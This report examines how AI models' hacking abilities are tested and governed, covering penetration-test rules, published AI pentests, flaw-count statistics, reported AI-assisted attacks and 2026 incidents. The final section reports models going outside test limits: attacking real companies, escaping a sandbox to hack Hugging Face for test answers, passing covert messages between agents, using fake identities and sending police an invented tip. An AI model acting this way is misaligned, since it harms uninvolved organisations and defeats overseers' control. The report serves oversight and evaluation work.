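Governments could judge whether a model is dangerous independently of its developer. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that a White House official said the government had finished the framework by the deadline and was discussing next steps. The government invites developers to submit models before release but doesn't require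 them to.

But the government used export controls to suspend two of Anthropic's models in the same month as the order, so a developer might reasonably doubt that it can refuse a test without consequences.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, is the US government's main contact with AI companies for voluntary testing. The Commerce Department gave it that role in June 2025, when it renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI. CAISI also leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, including cyber capabilities. This makes it an obvious candidate to run tests under the new framework, but the public can't easily tell how CAISI and other agencies divide the work.

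The government has kept at least some of its plans secret. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the safety measures under discussion as secret and reported that lawmakers had criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". If those measures include the framework's tests, outsiders can't check which results would worry the government or how it would respond.

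Some secrecy is justified because future models could learn the answers to published tasks, and details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. But AISI keeps its tasks private while publishing its conditions, success counts and many of its mistakes. The US government could do the same, and people outside it could then better judge a developer's statement that its model had passed the government's tests.

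## What does an authorized penetration test of a sensitive network involve?

Most of the tests described so far took place on networks that the evaluators had built and could break without serious consequences. A penetration test of a bank or a military network puts real payments or operations at risk, so the people in charge must decide in advance what the testers may do, who should know about the test and what happens if something goes wrong.

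Several governments and regulators have published guidance on authorized penetration testing. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) gives NIST's advice to US federal agencies, though other organisations may also follow it. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains CBEST, a scheme British regulators have used since 2014 to test the defences of important financial firms. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains a similar scheme for the EU.

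EU law now requires the most important banks to undergo these tests. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) explains that the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires one at least every three years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules, and ECB (2025) notes that these rules and DORA take precedence over TIBER-EU.

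The US Department of Defense has its own red teams, groups that imitate attackers. DoD (2024) sets out who may send them into military networks and what must happen afterwards.

### Who can give permission?

Permission is the legal difference between a tester and a criminal, who may type the same commands. In a CBEST test, the testing firm must make sure it has permission to test every system in scope, or it could breach Britain's hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act. Legality also depends on authorization under the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

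Permission has to come from someone entitled to give it. Suppose the payroll company from the first section keeps its server on another firm's network. Scarfone and colleagues advise that the other firm will usually have to consent in writing too. They also tell testers to check that the internet addresses on their list belong to the client. By the same reasoning, an AI developer can't authorize its model to attack someone else's network, however much control it has over the model.

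The leader of the test team and the client's senior managers sign the agreement. Scarfone and colleagues recommend involving lawyers in any penetration test, partly to settle who pays if the testers cause damage.

US military red teams need two kinds of permission. First, the National Security Agency must certify the team and Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in cyberspace, must accredit it. Then the official responsible for the network must authorize the team to access it for a specific event.

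### The rules of engagement

The rules of engagement list the systems that testers may attack and the ones they must leave alone. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a payroll database, which an organisation puts on an "exclude list" if it considers the database too important to risk. The rules also limit what testers may do on a system. For instance, they might be allowed to read files but not to create or change them.

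The rules also give the testers' working hours, location and tools, and the people to call in an emergency. They list the addresses of the testers' machines so that administrators can tell the test from a real attack. Testers who want to depart from the rules normally need written permission from whoever signed them.

In CBEST, the scope starts with services whose failure could harm customers or the financial system. The regulator proposes the services, the bank identifies the systems behind them, and together they agree on what the testers should try to achieve, such as altering data or taking a system offline. A separate firm studies who might attack the bank and how, and the testers imitate those attackers. This makes the test more realistic, but it means the testers don't look for every flaw.

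The Bank of England suggests about six weeks for setting up a test, ten for studying the threats, 14 for planning, running and reviewing the attack, and four for closing. In practice the whole process takes nine to 12 months on average. Even if an AI model eliminated the 14-week phase, the suggested timetable would shrink by only about 40%.

### Who knows about the test?

A bank that undergoes a CBEST test keeps it secret from nearly all its staff, including the security team. A small control group of senior people, usually with one expert for each system, runs the test under a code name. If the secret gets out, the group must tell the regulator immediately. The secrecy lets the regulator learn whether the bank's defenders would notice a real attack and how they would respond.

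Scarfone and colleagues point out that secret tests cost more and carry more risk than announced ones, and miss many flaws, because testers generally get in through the simplest weakness and have to move slowly to avoid detection. But when administrators know about a test, they sometimes tighten their settings for its duration and loosen them afterwards.

Some people besides the testers need to know about the test, or the defenders might call in outside help to deal with an attack that isn't real. The US military uses "trusted agents", who sign non-disclosure agreements and can't reveal the red team's targets or timing without authorization.

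The client also has an incentive to do well in the test. Under CBEST, testing firms must report a bank if they suspect it of warning its security team about the test, leaving weak systems out of scope or pressing the testers for favourable findings.

### Keeping live services safe

CBEST and TIBER-EU tests take place on live systems. Scarfone and colleagues are more cautious and suggest using a copy if a technique could crash a service or expose personal data. They acknowledge that copies usually differ from the originals, so testers can miss flaws. A further reason for CBEST and TIBER-EU to accept the risk of live testing is that they test whether a bank's staff can detect and stop an attack, which a test on a copy of the bank's computers wouldn't show.

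The parties can limit the danger by stopping the attack just before it does harm. For example, a tester who gains the ability to wipe a database might report this instead of wiping it. The CBEST control group can also halt the test at any time if it fears damage or disruption.

Scarfone and colleagues want the rules of engagement to include both the conditions for halting a test and a procedure for restarting it. If testers discover a real intruder already in the network, they should report it at once and stop work on the affected systems while the owner responds. They should also report any critical flaw immediately instead of saving it for the final report.

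Testers usually have weeks, whereas real attackers may have months to prepare. If CBEST testers make slow progress, the bank can therefore give them a "leg up", or help reaching the next stage of the attack. The regulator must agree to this, and the final report must mention it. Someone who hears only that the testers reached the payment system can't tell whether they had help.

Testers keep a log of every command, with the time, the tool and the machines involved. The log helps the owner distinguish the testers' actions from a criminal's, and it protects the testers if someone blames them for an unrelated failure. Together, the logs and findings would also show an attacker how to break in, so testers encrypt them, restrict access to them and destroy them once they are no longer needed. CBEST firms remove personal information and technical details, such as system names, even from the reports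 they send to the regulator.

### Reporting, repair and retest

After the test, the testers report what they found and recommend repairs. Scarfone and colleagues say they should also look for underlying causes. A missing security update may be one person's oversight or a sign that nobody is responsible for updates. The owner should try each repair on a test system before installing it, and then have someone check that it worked, ideally by repeating the original attack.

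Organisations don't always fix the flaws that a test finds. Defense One's *Stop Hiding Vulnerabilities Found By Red Teams, Joint Staff to Tell Military* (2020) reported that the Defense Department's inspector general had found in 2012 that problems identified by red teams often went unfixed. The department has since tightened its rules, and each part of it must now document whether it has fixed, reduced or accepted every flaw that a red team finds. Accepting a flaw means knowingly leaving it in place, so a network can still have known flaws after the process is complete.

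CBEST has no pass mark. The bank and the regulator agree on a repair plan, and the regulator then follows the bank's progress for six to 12 months or longer.

The US military also resets the network after a test. Defenders who have learned to recognise the red team's addresses must delete their records of them and remove any blocks. Otherwise, they might do well in the next test simply by spotting the same team.

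### What changes on a classified network?

NIST's standards and guidelines don't apply to national security systems, which include classified networks. The DoD instruction covers military networks in general but leaves much of the detail to other documents, such as Cyber Command's Standing Ground Rules. The account below is therefore based partly on the instruction and partly on inference from how classified networks usually work.

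The most important difference is that a classified network normally has no direct connection to the internet. Information moves to or from less sensitive networks through tightly controlled equipment called a cross-domain solution, one of the technologies that US military red teams work with. An attacker on the internet therefore has no simple route in, so many tests probably start from inside. Testers also can't download a tool they forgot, so they have to bring everything they need.

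Testers need approval for everything they bring. DoD calls for a standard process for developing red-team tools, and Cyber Command can ask a team for the evidence behind its tool kit. Highly sensitive systems may have extra requirements. A laptop that has connected to a classified network may contain secrets, so its owner probably can't return it to ordinary use.

Some ordinary organisations ask testers for security clearances. On a classified network, testers must have both a clearance and a work-related reason to see the information. As a result, fewer people can run a test, and fewer can check it afterwards.

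The final report describes weaknesses in a network that holds secrets, so it will almost certainly be classified too. Officials may also want to hide that the test happened, since that could reveal which systems worry them. If they announce a result, outsiders will usually have to rely on a summary.

### What would an AI model add?

NIST's guide came out 14 years before ChatGPT, and the CBEST and military rules are about teams of people, so we can only infer how these documents would apply to an AI model.

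The first problem would be where to run the model. The leading closed-weight models normally run in data centres chosen by their developers, and users reach them over the internet, which isn't possible from a classified network. The developer would have to install a copy in a facility approved for classified information, and would want assurance that nobody could steal it. An open-weight model would be easier to install, but the strongest models are closed. These constraints wouldn't apply if the test used only unclassified code or an unclassified replica.

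Everything the model reads during the attack, including file names, passwords and perhaps the secrets the network protects, becomes part of its input. The network's owner would need to decide who could see these inputs and the model's replies, how long to keep them and whether anyone could use them for training. Developers often monitor their models for misuse, but on a classified network their staff would need clearances to do so. If the staff had no clearances, the agency running the test would have to do the monitoring itself.

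Somebody would also have to approve the model's actions. A model can't sign the rules of engagement or pay for damage, so the human team leader would remain responsible for what the model does. An attack may involve thousands of commands, so instead of approving each one, it might be more practical for the leader to let the model act freely within limits and require approval for risky steps, such as changing a file or entering a new part of the network.

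Instructions alone would be a weak way to enforce those limits, since a model may exceed its permitted scope, as Claude Mythos 5 sometimes did in an AISI test. The safest approach would be to configure the network so that the model could not reach anything on the exclude list. The supervisor would also need a way to cut off the model instantly, because it could do a lot of damage while people coordinated a response by phone.

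Logging AI agents would be easier than logging human testers, since every command passes through the scaffold. The log would need to include the model's exact version, its instructions, the output of its tools and any human help. Scarfone and colleagues recommend giving each human tester a separate account, which would be sensible for AI agents too. If 64 agents shared one account, investigators would struggle to tell which one had caused a problem.

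### Four ways to test "classified systems"

Suppose that a defence agency keeps its informants' names in a database on a classified network, and wants to know whether an AI model could steal them. It could arrange the test in four ways:

| Arrangement | What success would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| The model reviews the database program's source code and finds a flaw | The program contains a weakness, if experts confirm it | That an exploit works, or that an attacker could reach the agency's copy |
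| The model attacks a replica and extracts invented names | The attack works on a network built to the same design | That it would work on the live network, with its actual settings, updates and defenders |
| The model starts with an employee's account on the live network and reaches the names | The internal protections failed against someone who already had that access | That an outsider could have got that access |
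| The model starts outside the live network and reaches the names | At least one complete route existed at the time | That the route is still open, or that the model could use it reliably and unnoticed |

Anyone could describe a success in any of these tests as "AI breaks into classified systems", which is close to what a US senator said in June 2026. That description would be most misleading for the code review, because the model never touches the network and the code might not be secret. A code review can also miss important problems. Scarfone and colleagues note that reading the source code won't reveal weaknesses in the connections between components, or mistakes made while installing the program.

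The replica's value depends on how closely it matches the original. A successful attack would be a serious warning if the agency's engineers had copied every setting the week before, but if a contractor had built the replica from an old diagram, the attack might depend on a weakness that the real network never had.

A test from inside the live network avoids these problems, and it may be the most useful of the four for the agency because spies can recruit employees and attackers can steal their passwords. The result still depends heavily on the starting account. Reaching the names from a clerk's account would be alarming, but reaching them from an administrator's account might only confirm that administrators can read the database.

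A successful attack from outside would be the most serious result, but "outside" could mean the internet or a less sensitive government network that already has a controlled link to the classified one. Success from the internet would be much more surprising, because the model would have to cross the separation between the networks. If someone helped it cross, the test would be closer to two shorter tests without the hardest part.

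Administrators of a live network can set their monitoring equipment to ignore traffic from the testers' machines. This prevents false alarms, but a model that reaches the names under those conditions hasn't shown that it could avoid detection.

### What could a public summary include?

Officials can publish useful results without exposing a network's weaknesses. British regulators combine the findings of many CBEST tests and leave out the firms' names, as the Bank of England (2025) did for a recent group. An agency that has run only one test can't combine its findings with others, but it can leave out system names, addresses, settings and commands, which outsiders don't need in order to understand what the test showed.

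The summary should state which of the four arrangements the agency used, who authorized the test, which model took part and whether its safeguards were on. It should give the model's starting access, its objective, the number of attempts and successes, and any human help. It should disclose whether the defenders knew about the test, whether they detected the model and whether the model stayed within scope. The agency could wait to publish until it has repaired the flaws and repeated the test.

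The result could fit in a paragraph, as in this invented example: "In March, with the agency's written permission, cleared staff ran one AI model ten times against a replica of a classified network. The model's safeguards were off. It started with an ordinary employee's account, had no human help and reached the target database in four of the ten runs. It stayed within scope, and no defenders were active. The agency has since repaired the flaws on the live network, and a second test confirmed the repairs."

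## What have authorized tests and reported attacks shown about AI models on real systems?

Few organisations that let AI models attack their own systems publish the results. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the institute's two-week attack on a staging copy of its research platform. A UK Government case study covers weekly sessions in which the Government Cyber Coordination Centre searched the government's public code. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents and ten human professionals on the same live university network. The best agent used ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers built.

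| Test | Target | Starting access | Human help | Findings | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Staging copy of its research platform | An ordinary researcher's account | From none to approval of every action | Several serious flaws | No figure published |
| Coordination Centre | Public code of nine government organisations | The code | Staff built the tools and checked the results | 407 | No figure published |
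| ARTEMIS, best version | University network of about 8,000 machines | A student's account | None, though supervisors could stop it | 11 | 9 (82%) |
| Ten professionals | The same network | A student's account | – | 71 | 69 (97%) |

The professionals' total counts a flaw more than once if several people found it. Together they found 49 different flaws.

### AISI's platform and the government's code

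AISI assumed that an attacker had already taken over a researcher's account, and told the models to reach other people's data or passwords. The test used a staging copy of the platform that held no real data, but the copy's weaknesses also existed in the live platform.

The simplest of the three methods AISI tried was to have a commercial coding agent read the platform's source code and report possible flaws. This produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" flaws, but many of those flaws were less serious than the model had rated them, or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and protections elsewhere in the code already dealt with others. Only experienced engineers could tell which reports mattered, so this method took the most staff time, even though it was the easiest to start.

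The other two methods attacked the running copy. One used an autonomous agent, and in the other a security researcher worked with a model and approved each of its actions. Both found a five-step route from an ordinary account to other users' work. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in token costs.

This is good evidence that models can combine several weaknesses into one attack on a real platform, as they are tested to do in cyber ranges. It doesn't show how reliably they can do so, because AISI didn't publish the number of attempts or the share of reports that proved correct.

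The staging copy had the same monitoring as the live platform. A basic commercial alert system raised no alarm about the autonomous agent. A more advanced one detected some of the agent's behaviour, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials, but AISI doesn't say whether staff would have reacted in time to stop a real intruder.

The Coordination Centre's 407 findings cost £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each, not counting salaries. Departments already knew about some of the flaws and had other protections in place, and the centre doesn't say how many were new. One of the most serious would have let an outsider run code on a machine that helps maintain an important government service, just by posting a comment on a public page. The departments fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that attackers had used any of the 407.

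The centre concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how teams organised the work. One team passed each piece of code through six AI stages, each checking the one before, and a person then verified the results. AISI also found that every model it tried turned up something worth fixing, but credits the most capable ones with linking several flaws into a longer attack. This may explain why models that perform similarly at reading code can get such different results on a range like Zero Energy.

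### ARTEMIS against professional testers

Of the three, only the university study compared models with people on the same target. Lin and colleagues paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. They ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours but counted only the first ten.

ARTEMIS uses one model to supervise several others, which can investigate different machines at the same time. Another component checks each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. The best version used Claude Sonnet 4 for most of the work and a mix of models as supervisor. It came second overall on a score that combined how serious the flaws were with how hard they were to find and exploit. It would have come third on the number of valid findings alone, so its high rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. But the researchers ran each version only once and acknowledge that the study was too small for reliable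 statistical comparisons.

A second version of ARTEMIS ran entirely on GPT-5. Only six of its 11 findings were valid, though it outscored half the professionals. GPT-5 did much worse with CyAgent, a simpler scaffold, and finished last among the agents and people that found anything. But on the Cybench capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 had scored 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent. An evaluator with only those scores would have expected little difference on the live network, where a scaffold has to keep track of hours of work across thousands of machines, which small puzzles don't require.

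ARTEMIS made some mistakes that a person would rarely make. It reported that it had logged in with a default password when the website had only sent it back to the login page. It also struggled with programs that need a mouse and a screen, and it did not find a way to control some Windows machines, though eight of the ten professionals did. But it broke into an old server that none of the professionals exploited, because their browsers would not open the server's outdated page.

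Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that ARTEMIS had missed, and it found each of them at least once. It apparently had more trouble noticing what to investigate than carrying out the attack.

The study's best-known cost figure, $18 an hour, is for the GPT-5 version. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 the researchers give for a professional. Neither the $18 nor the $59 includes the cost of the people who watched the agents throughout the test.

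The university's IT staff knew about the ARTEMIS test and let through suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The test therefore showed that ARTEMIS could find real flaws on a live network, but not that it could do so against defenders trying to stop it.

The models in the study are now well out of date, and companies have begun selling this kind of test. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) says that Amazon launched an autonomous penetration-testing service in March 2026 and that a competitor, XBOW, reported success rates of up to 84.62% on its own benchmarks. A customer can't tell from such a score what share of the flaws reported on its own network would be real. AISI's exercise is a more informative successor to ARTEMIS, although no professionals worked separately for comparison.

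### Why counts of flaws mislead

The largest public count of AI-discovered flaws comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its strongest models so that they can find and fix flaws in important software. It also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, the people who look after each project. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results of its own searches on a dashboard, with these totals for 2 November:

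| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic's models found nearly 38,000 possible flaws and led to 629 fixes, and a public claim could accurately cite either number. The numbers differ so much partly because checking is slow. Anthropic acknowledges in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it doesn't have enough people to validate everything its models find.

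The firms judged 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed to be real, but they had reviewed only 17% of the total. Anthropic prioritizes flaws that look serious, so the rate could be quite different for the rest. Maintainers also received 3,225 reports that had not gone through this review, in some cases because they had asked for them.

Duplicates are another problem. Anthropic's public ledger of flaws it has reported or plans to report had 7,349 entries in November, of which 1,654 were duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings, so Anthropic had counted many flaws twice. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck instead took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited,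 but the definition does not support that reading. The 94.2% figure has a related weakness, since it includes real flaws that someone else had already reported.

Models also overrate the severity of flaws. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports May figures for 1,752 flaws rated high or critical before review. Reviewers found that 165 weren't real and that about three times as many, 493, were real but less serious, which left 1,094 confirmed as high or critical.

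A real bug may not be a vulnerability. In November, Anthropic sent 45 reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. The project's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team accepted only five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and the remaining report was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

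Of the 45 curl reports, 41 (91%) identified a genuine problem, which is close to Anthropic's 94.2% figure. Only 11% identified a vulnerability by curl's standards, which the project had recently made stricter. VulnCheck had questioned Anthropic's figure using an earlier, incomplete count from curl.

Anthropic and VulnCheck disagree about the number of fixes too. VulnCheck counts the 217 ledger entries that Anthropic has marked as fixed. Anthropic's total of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two counts and found VulnCheck's individual figures accurate but its interpretation too harsh. It also noted that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the dashboard leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products.

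The higher figure seems fairer, but it still means that maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some delay is normal, and the severity of the flaws matters as well as the number fixed, since maintainers can reasonably leave a trivial flaw until later. But maintainers are under pressure. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's criticism that Anthropic is shifting the work of checking flaws onto the volunteers and small teams it promised to help.

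VulnCheck also traced the discovery of 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or the project may have worked as intended, with maintainers fixing the useful ones before attackers could exploit them.

The count of 6,009 flaws that outside firms confirmed is the best of these figures for judging what the models can do. It is strong evidence that models can find real flaws in large amounts of software, but it doesn't show how many of those flaws a model could exploit, or whether an attacker could reach them on a particular company's network.

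### What reported attacks measure

Criminals and spies don't publish their methods or success rates, so evidence about their use of AI comes mainly from victims and the agencies that help them. In September 2026, Martin, a journalist at The Record, reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates since June, but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Martin didn't attribute that observation to any official.

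Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks increase markedly between September and late November, with victims in several sectors. The attackers used scaffolds originally built for authorized testing, along with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Reports linked one such scaffold, Artex, to a break-in at the European Commission in October.

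The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools their agents used gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The agents added speed, persistence and low cost. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

Attacks can therefore rise sharply without any improvement in the models' skill. Suppose a gang tries to break into 50 companies a month by hand and succeeds 1% of the time, or about once every two months. If an agent lets it try 5,000 companies a month at the same success rate, it will break into 50 a month, a hundred times as many as before. Most of the victims will have weak defences, because an attacker who succeeds only 1% of the time mostly gets into the easiest targets.

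The number of attacks also depends on how quickly attackers adopt the technology. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can adopt it more freely than defenders can, because an attacker's agent can easily check whether an exploit worked and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender's agent may have no clear sign of success, and one mistake could shut down the company it is meant to protect.

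The quiet months before September were poor evidence that models could not attack real systems, because attackers may not yet have had suitable tools or may have been doing well enough without them. The later rise is equally poor evidence about the newest models, since many attackers were probably using open-weight models that lag months behind.

Agencies also see only the attacks that somebody notices. The NCSC described the current tools as noisy and easy to detect, so its reports probably include a larger share of clumsy attacks than of careful ones. Some of the reported increase could come from defenders learning to recognise the tools, although the NCSC presented it as a real rise.

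### Do range results carry over to defended networks?

There are good reasons to take the range results seriously. AISI's models found a five-step attack on a real platform that wasn't built as a test. ARTEMIS, which used models far weaker than those of late 2026, competed with professionals on a live network. Recent attacks through familiar weaknesses also suggest that many companies are easier targets than Zero Energy.

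The main counterargument is that no defenders tried to stop the models in any of these tests. The university's staff deliberately let ARTEMIS continue, and AISI's better monitoring system detected some of its agent's activity.

How much this matters depends on how quickly defenders respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took about 15 hours. If defenders had a 10% chance each hour of detecting and removing an intruder, the intruder would last the full 15 hours about 21% of the time. With a 1% chance, it would last that long 86% of the time. These chances are invented, and a model might work faster or more stealthily if it knew someone was watching. But they show how the same perfect score could mean a much more serious threat to one company than to another.

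Range results therefore probably carry over well to networks that nobody watches closely, if an attacker can get a foothold. For well-defended networks, the results are better evidence of what a model could do if it went unnoticed than of how often it would succeed. The authorized tests published so far don't measure how often defenders would catch the model.

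## What happens when a model under test acts outside the agreed limits?

In 2026, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that AI models had gone outside the scope of a test and acted against people or organisations that had not agreed to take part. A human tester who did this would break the rules of engagement and perhaps the law. Such incidents also make test results harder to interpret, because a model that leaves the test may show real ability without doing the task it was set.

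### AISI's July test

AISI's *Incident Report* covers a test that compared a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, an agent took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized:

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
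| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions as part of one sustained effort. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

AISI had deliberately opened internet access so that the agents could download tools, so they didn't have to break out of anything. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. Some of the task instructions were wrong and led the agent to conclude that the range had no solution within scope. These errors can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also overstepped in some runs where the instructions were right. OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but did not specify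 how they could use the internet.

AISI contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it, but by then it had been going on for three days. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

### Tests that should have been offline

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. All six were capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks in an environment run by Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In one task, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. OpenAI disclosed a similar accident in Irregular's tests, in which one of its models broke into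 a real website whose name matched the fictional target's.

The three Claude models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation after all. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

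In July Anthropic described what happened as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. In September it said it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with stronger hints that the systems were real, and it still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's restraint also looked partly due to chance, because it continued in most reruns. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty set-up. The later explanation is more convincing because it rests on experiments.

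Anthropic had also missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running the ExploitGym test in July, mostly on an internal research model, with reduced safeguards. The agents used previously unknown flaws to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. They also found a way to leave messages for one another, so agents working on separate tasks could share what they had learned.

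ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. This suggests that very hard or impossible tasks provoke the behaviour, although agents that finish quickly also have less reason to ask for help.

In a letter from several US states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its isolated environment was isolated. OpenAI says that it had tested the environment and that the agents used flaws nobody knew about. This is a fair defence of the original design but a weaker defence of the decision to keep testing in July, because an OpenAI team had seen an agent get forbidden internet access in late May. The staff who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that was. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical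 report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company as saying that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's own summary says that they "should have".

### Government websites, in disclosures and headlines

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways. The company said the agents had read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and public census data, Huamani and Burke (2026) report for the Associated Press in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used SEC passwords or seen anything confidential.

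Separately, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. The department found no impact, and OpenAI said it was reviewing the report. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) later described a second failed attempt, against a Canadian federal agency, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. They found no case in which agents had reached non-public information.

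DiMolfetta's (2026) headline, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, combines the two accounts. Someone who read only the headline could easily think the agents had taken confidential SEC data, or that OpenAI had confirmed the hacking attempt.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed on 9 October. It describes Claude exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around restrictions on data, and evading the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department an invented tip about a homicide. The headline of Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break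 into government websites* (2026) describes the use of a software flaw much more accurately than it describes the police tip.

Some headlines held up well. *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (Kelley, 2026) matched what Anthropic had said in July. The word "rogue" in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) seemed too strong at the time, because the company's first account (OpenAI, 2026) described the models as single-mindedly pursuing test answers. It looked like less of an exaggeration after OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access for the group.

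The order of events makes it unlikely that Hugging Face took part in a publicity stunt, though the legal news service Out-Law notes that some commentators suspected one. As the programmer Simon Willison points out, Hugging Face published its account of the attack on 16 July, when it didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later.

### Who was harmed, and who was told?

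| Incident | Harm to outsiders, according to the organisations involved | Who was told |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's July test | None found, though some actions had a limited real effect | GitHub (which hosted the open-source project), the users the agents had contacted and other affected parties |
| Claude in Irregular's tests, first three incidents | One company lost user data and had records deleted; harmful code ran on 15 outside systems and led to a break-in at a security company; a third company had an application compromised | All affected parties; the first two that Anthropic reached had not noticed |
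| OpenAI model in Irregular's tests | One website's own data affected | Affected third parties |
| Hugging Face | Agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data; they also used four accounts on other services | Hugging Face, the owners of the other services and, on 21 July, the public |
| OpenAI agents on government sites | None found | Organisations whose systems OpenAI thinks may be affected |
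| Claude on real websites | "Minimal" | The White House and every agency involved |

These accounts come mostly from the organisations that ran the models and are probably incomplete. In September The Express Tribune (2026) carried a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten undisclosed websites for unauthorized messages, which was closer to spam than to hacking. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* has since set out rules for disclosing such behaviour. Outside reviews should help too. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents.

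### What the incidents do to the evidence

The Hugging Face break-in is strong evidence that models can attack a real company, but almost no evidence about whether they could do the ExploitGym tasks they were stuck on. Unlike the published authorized tests, it involved defenders who were trying to keep intruders out. Hugging Face's team detected and stopped the intrusion, though only after the agents had got a long way in. This is a single case, with many agents and an enormous amount of computation, and nobody knows how many similar attempts would fail. Anthropic's July incidents required much less skill, since the models used basic techniques against poorly protected systems.

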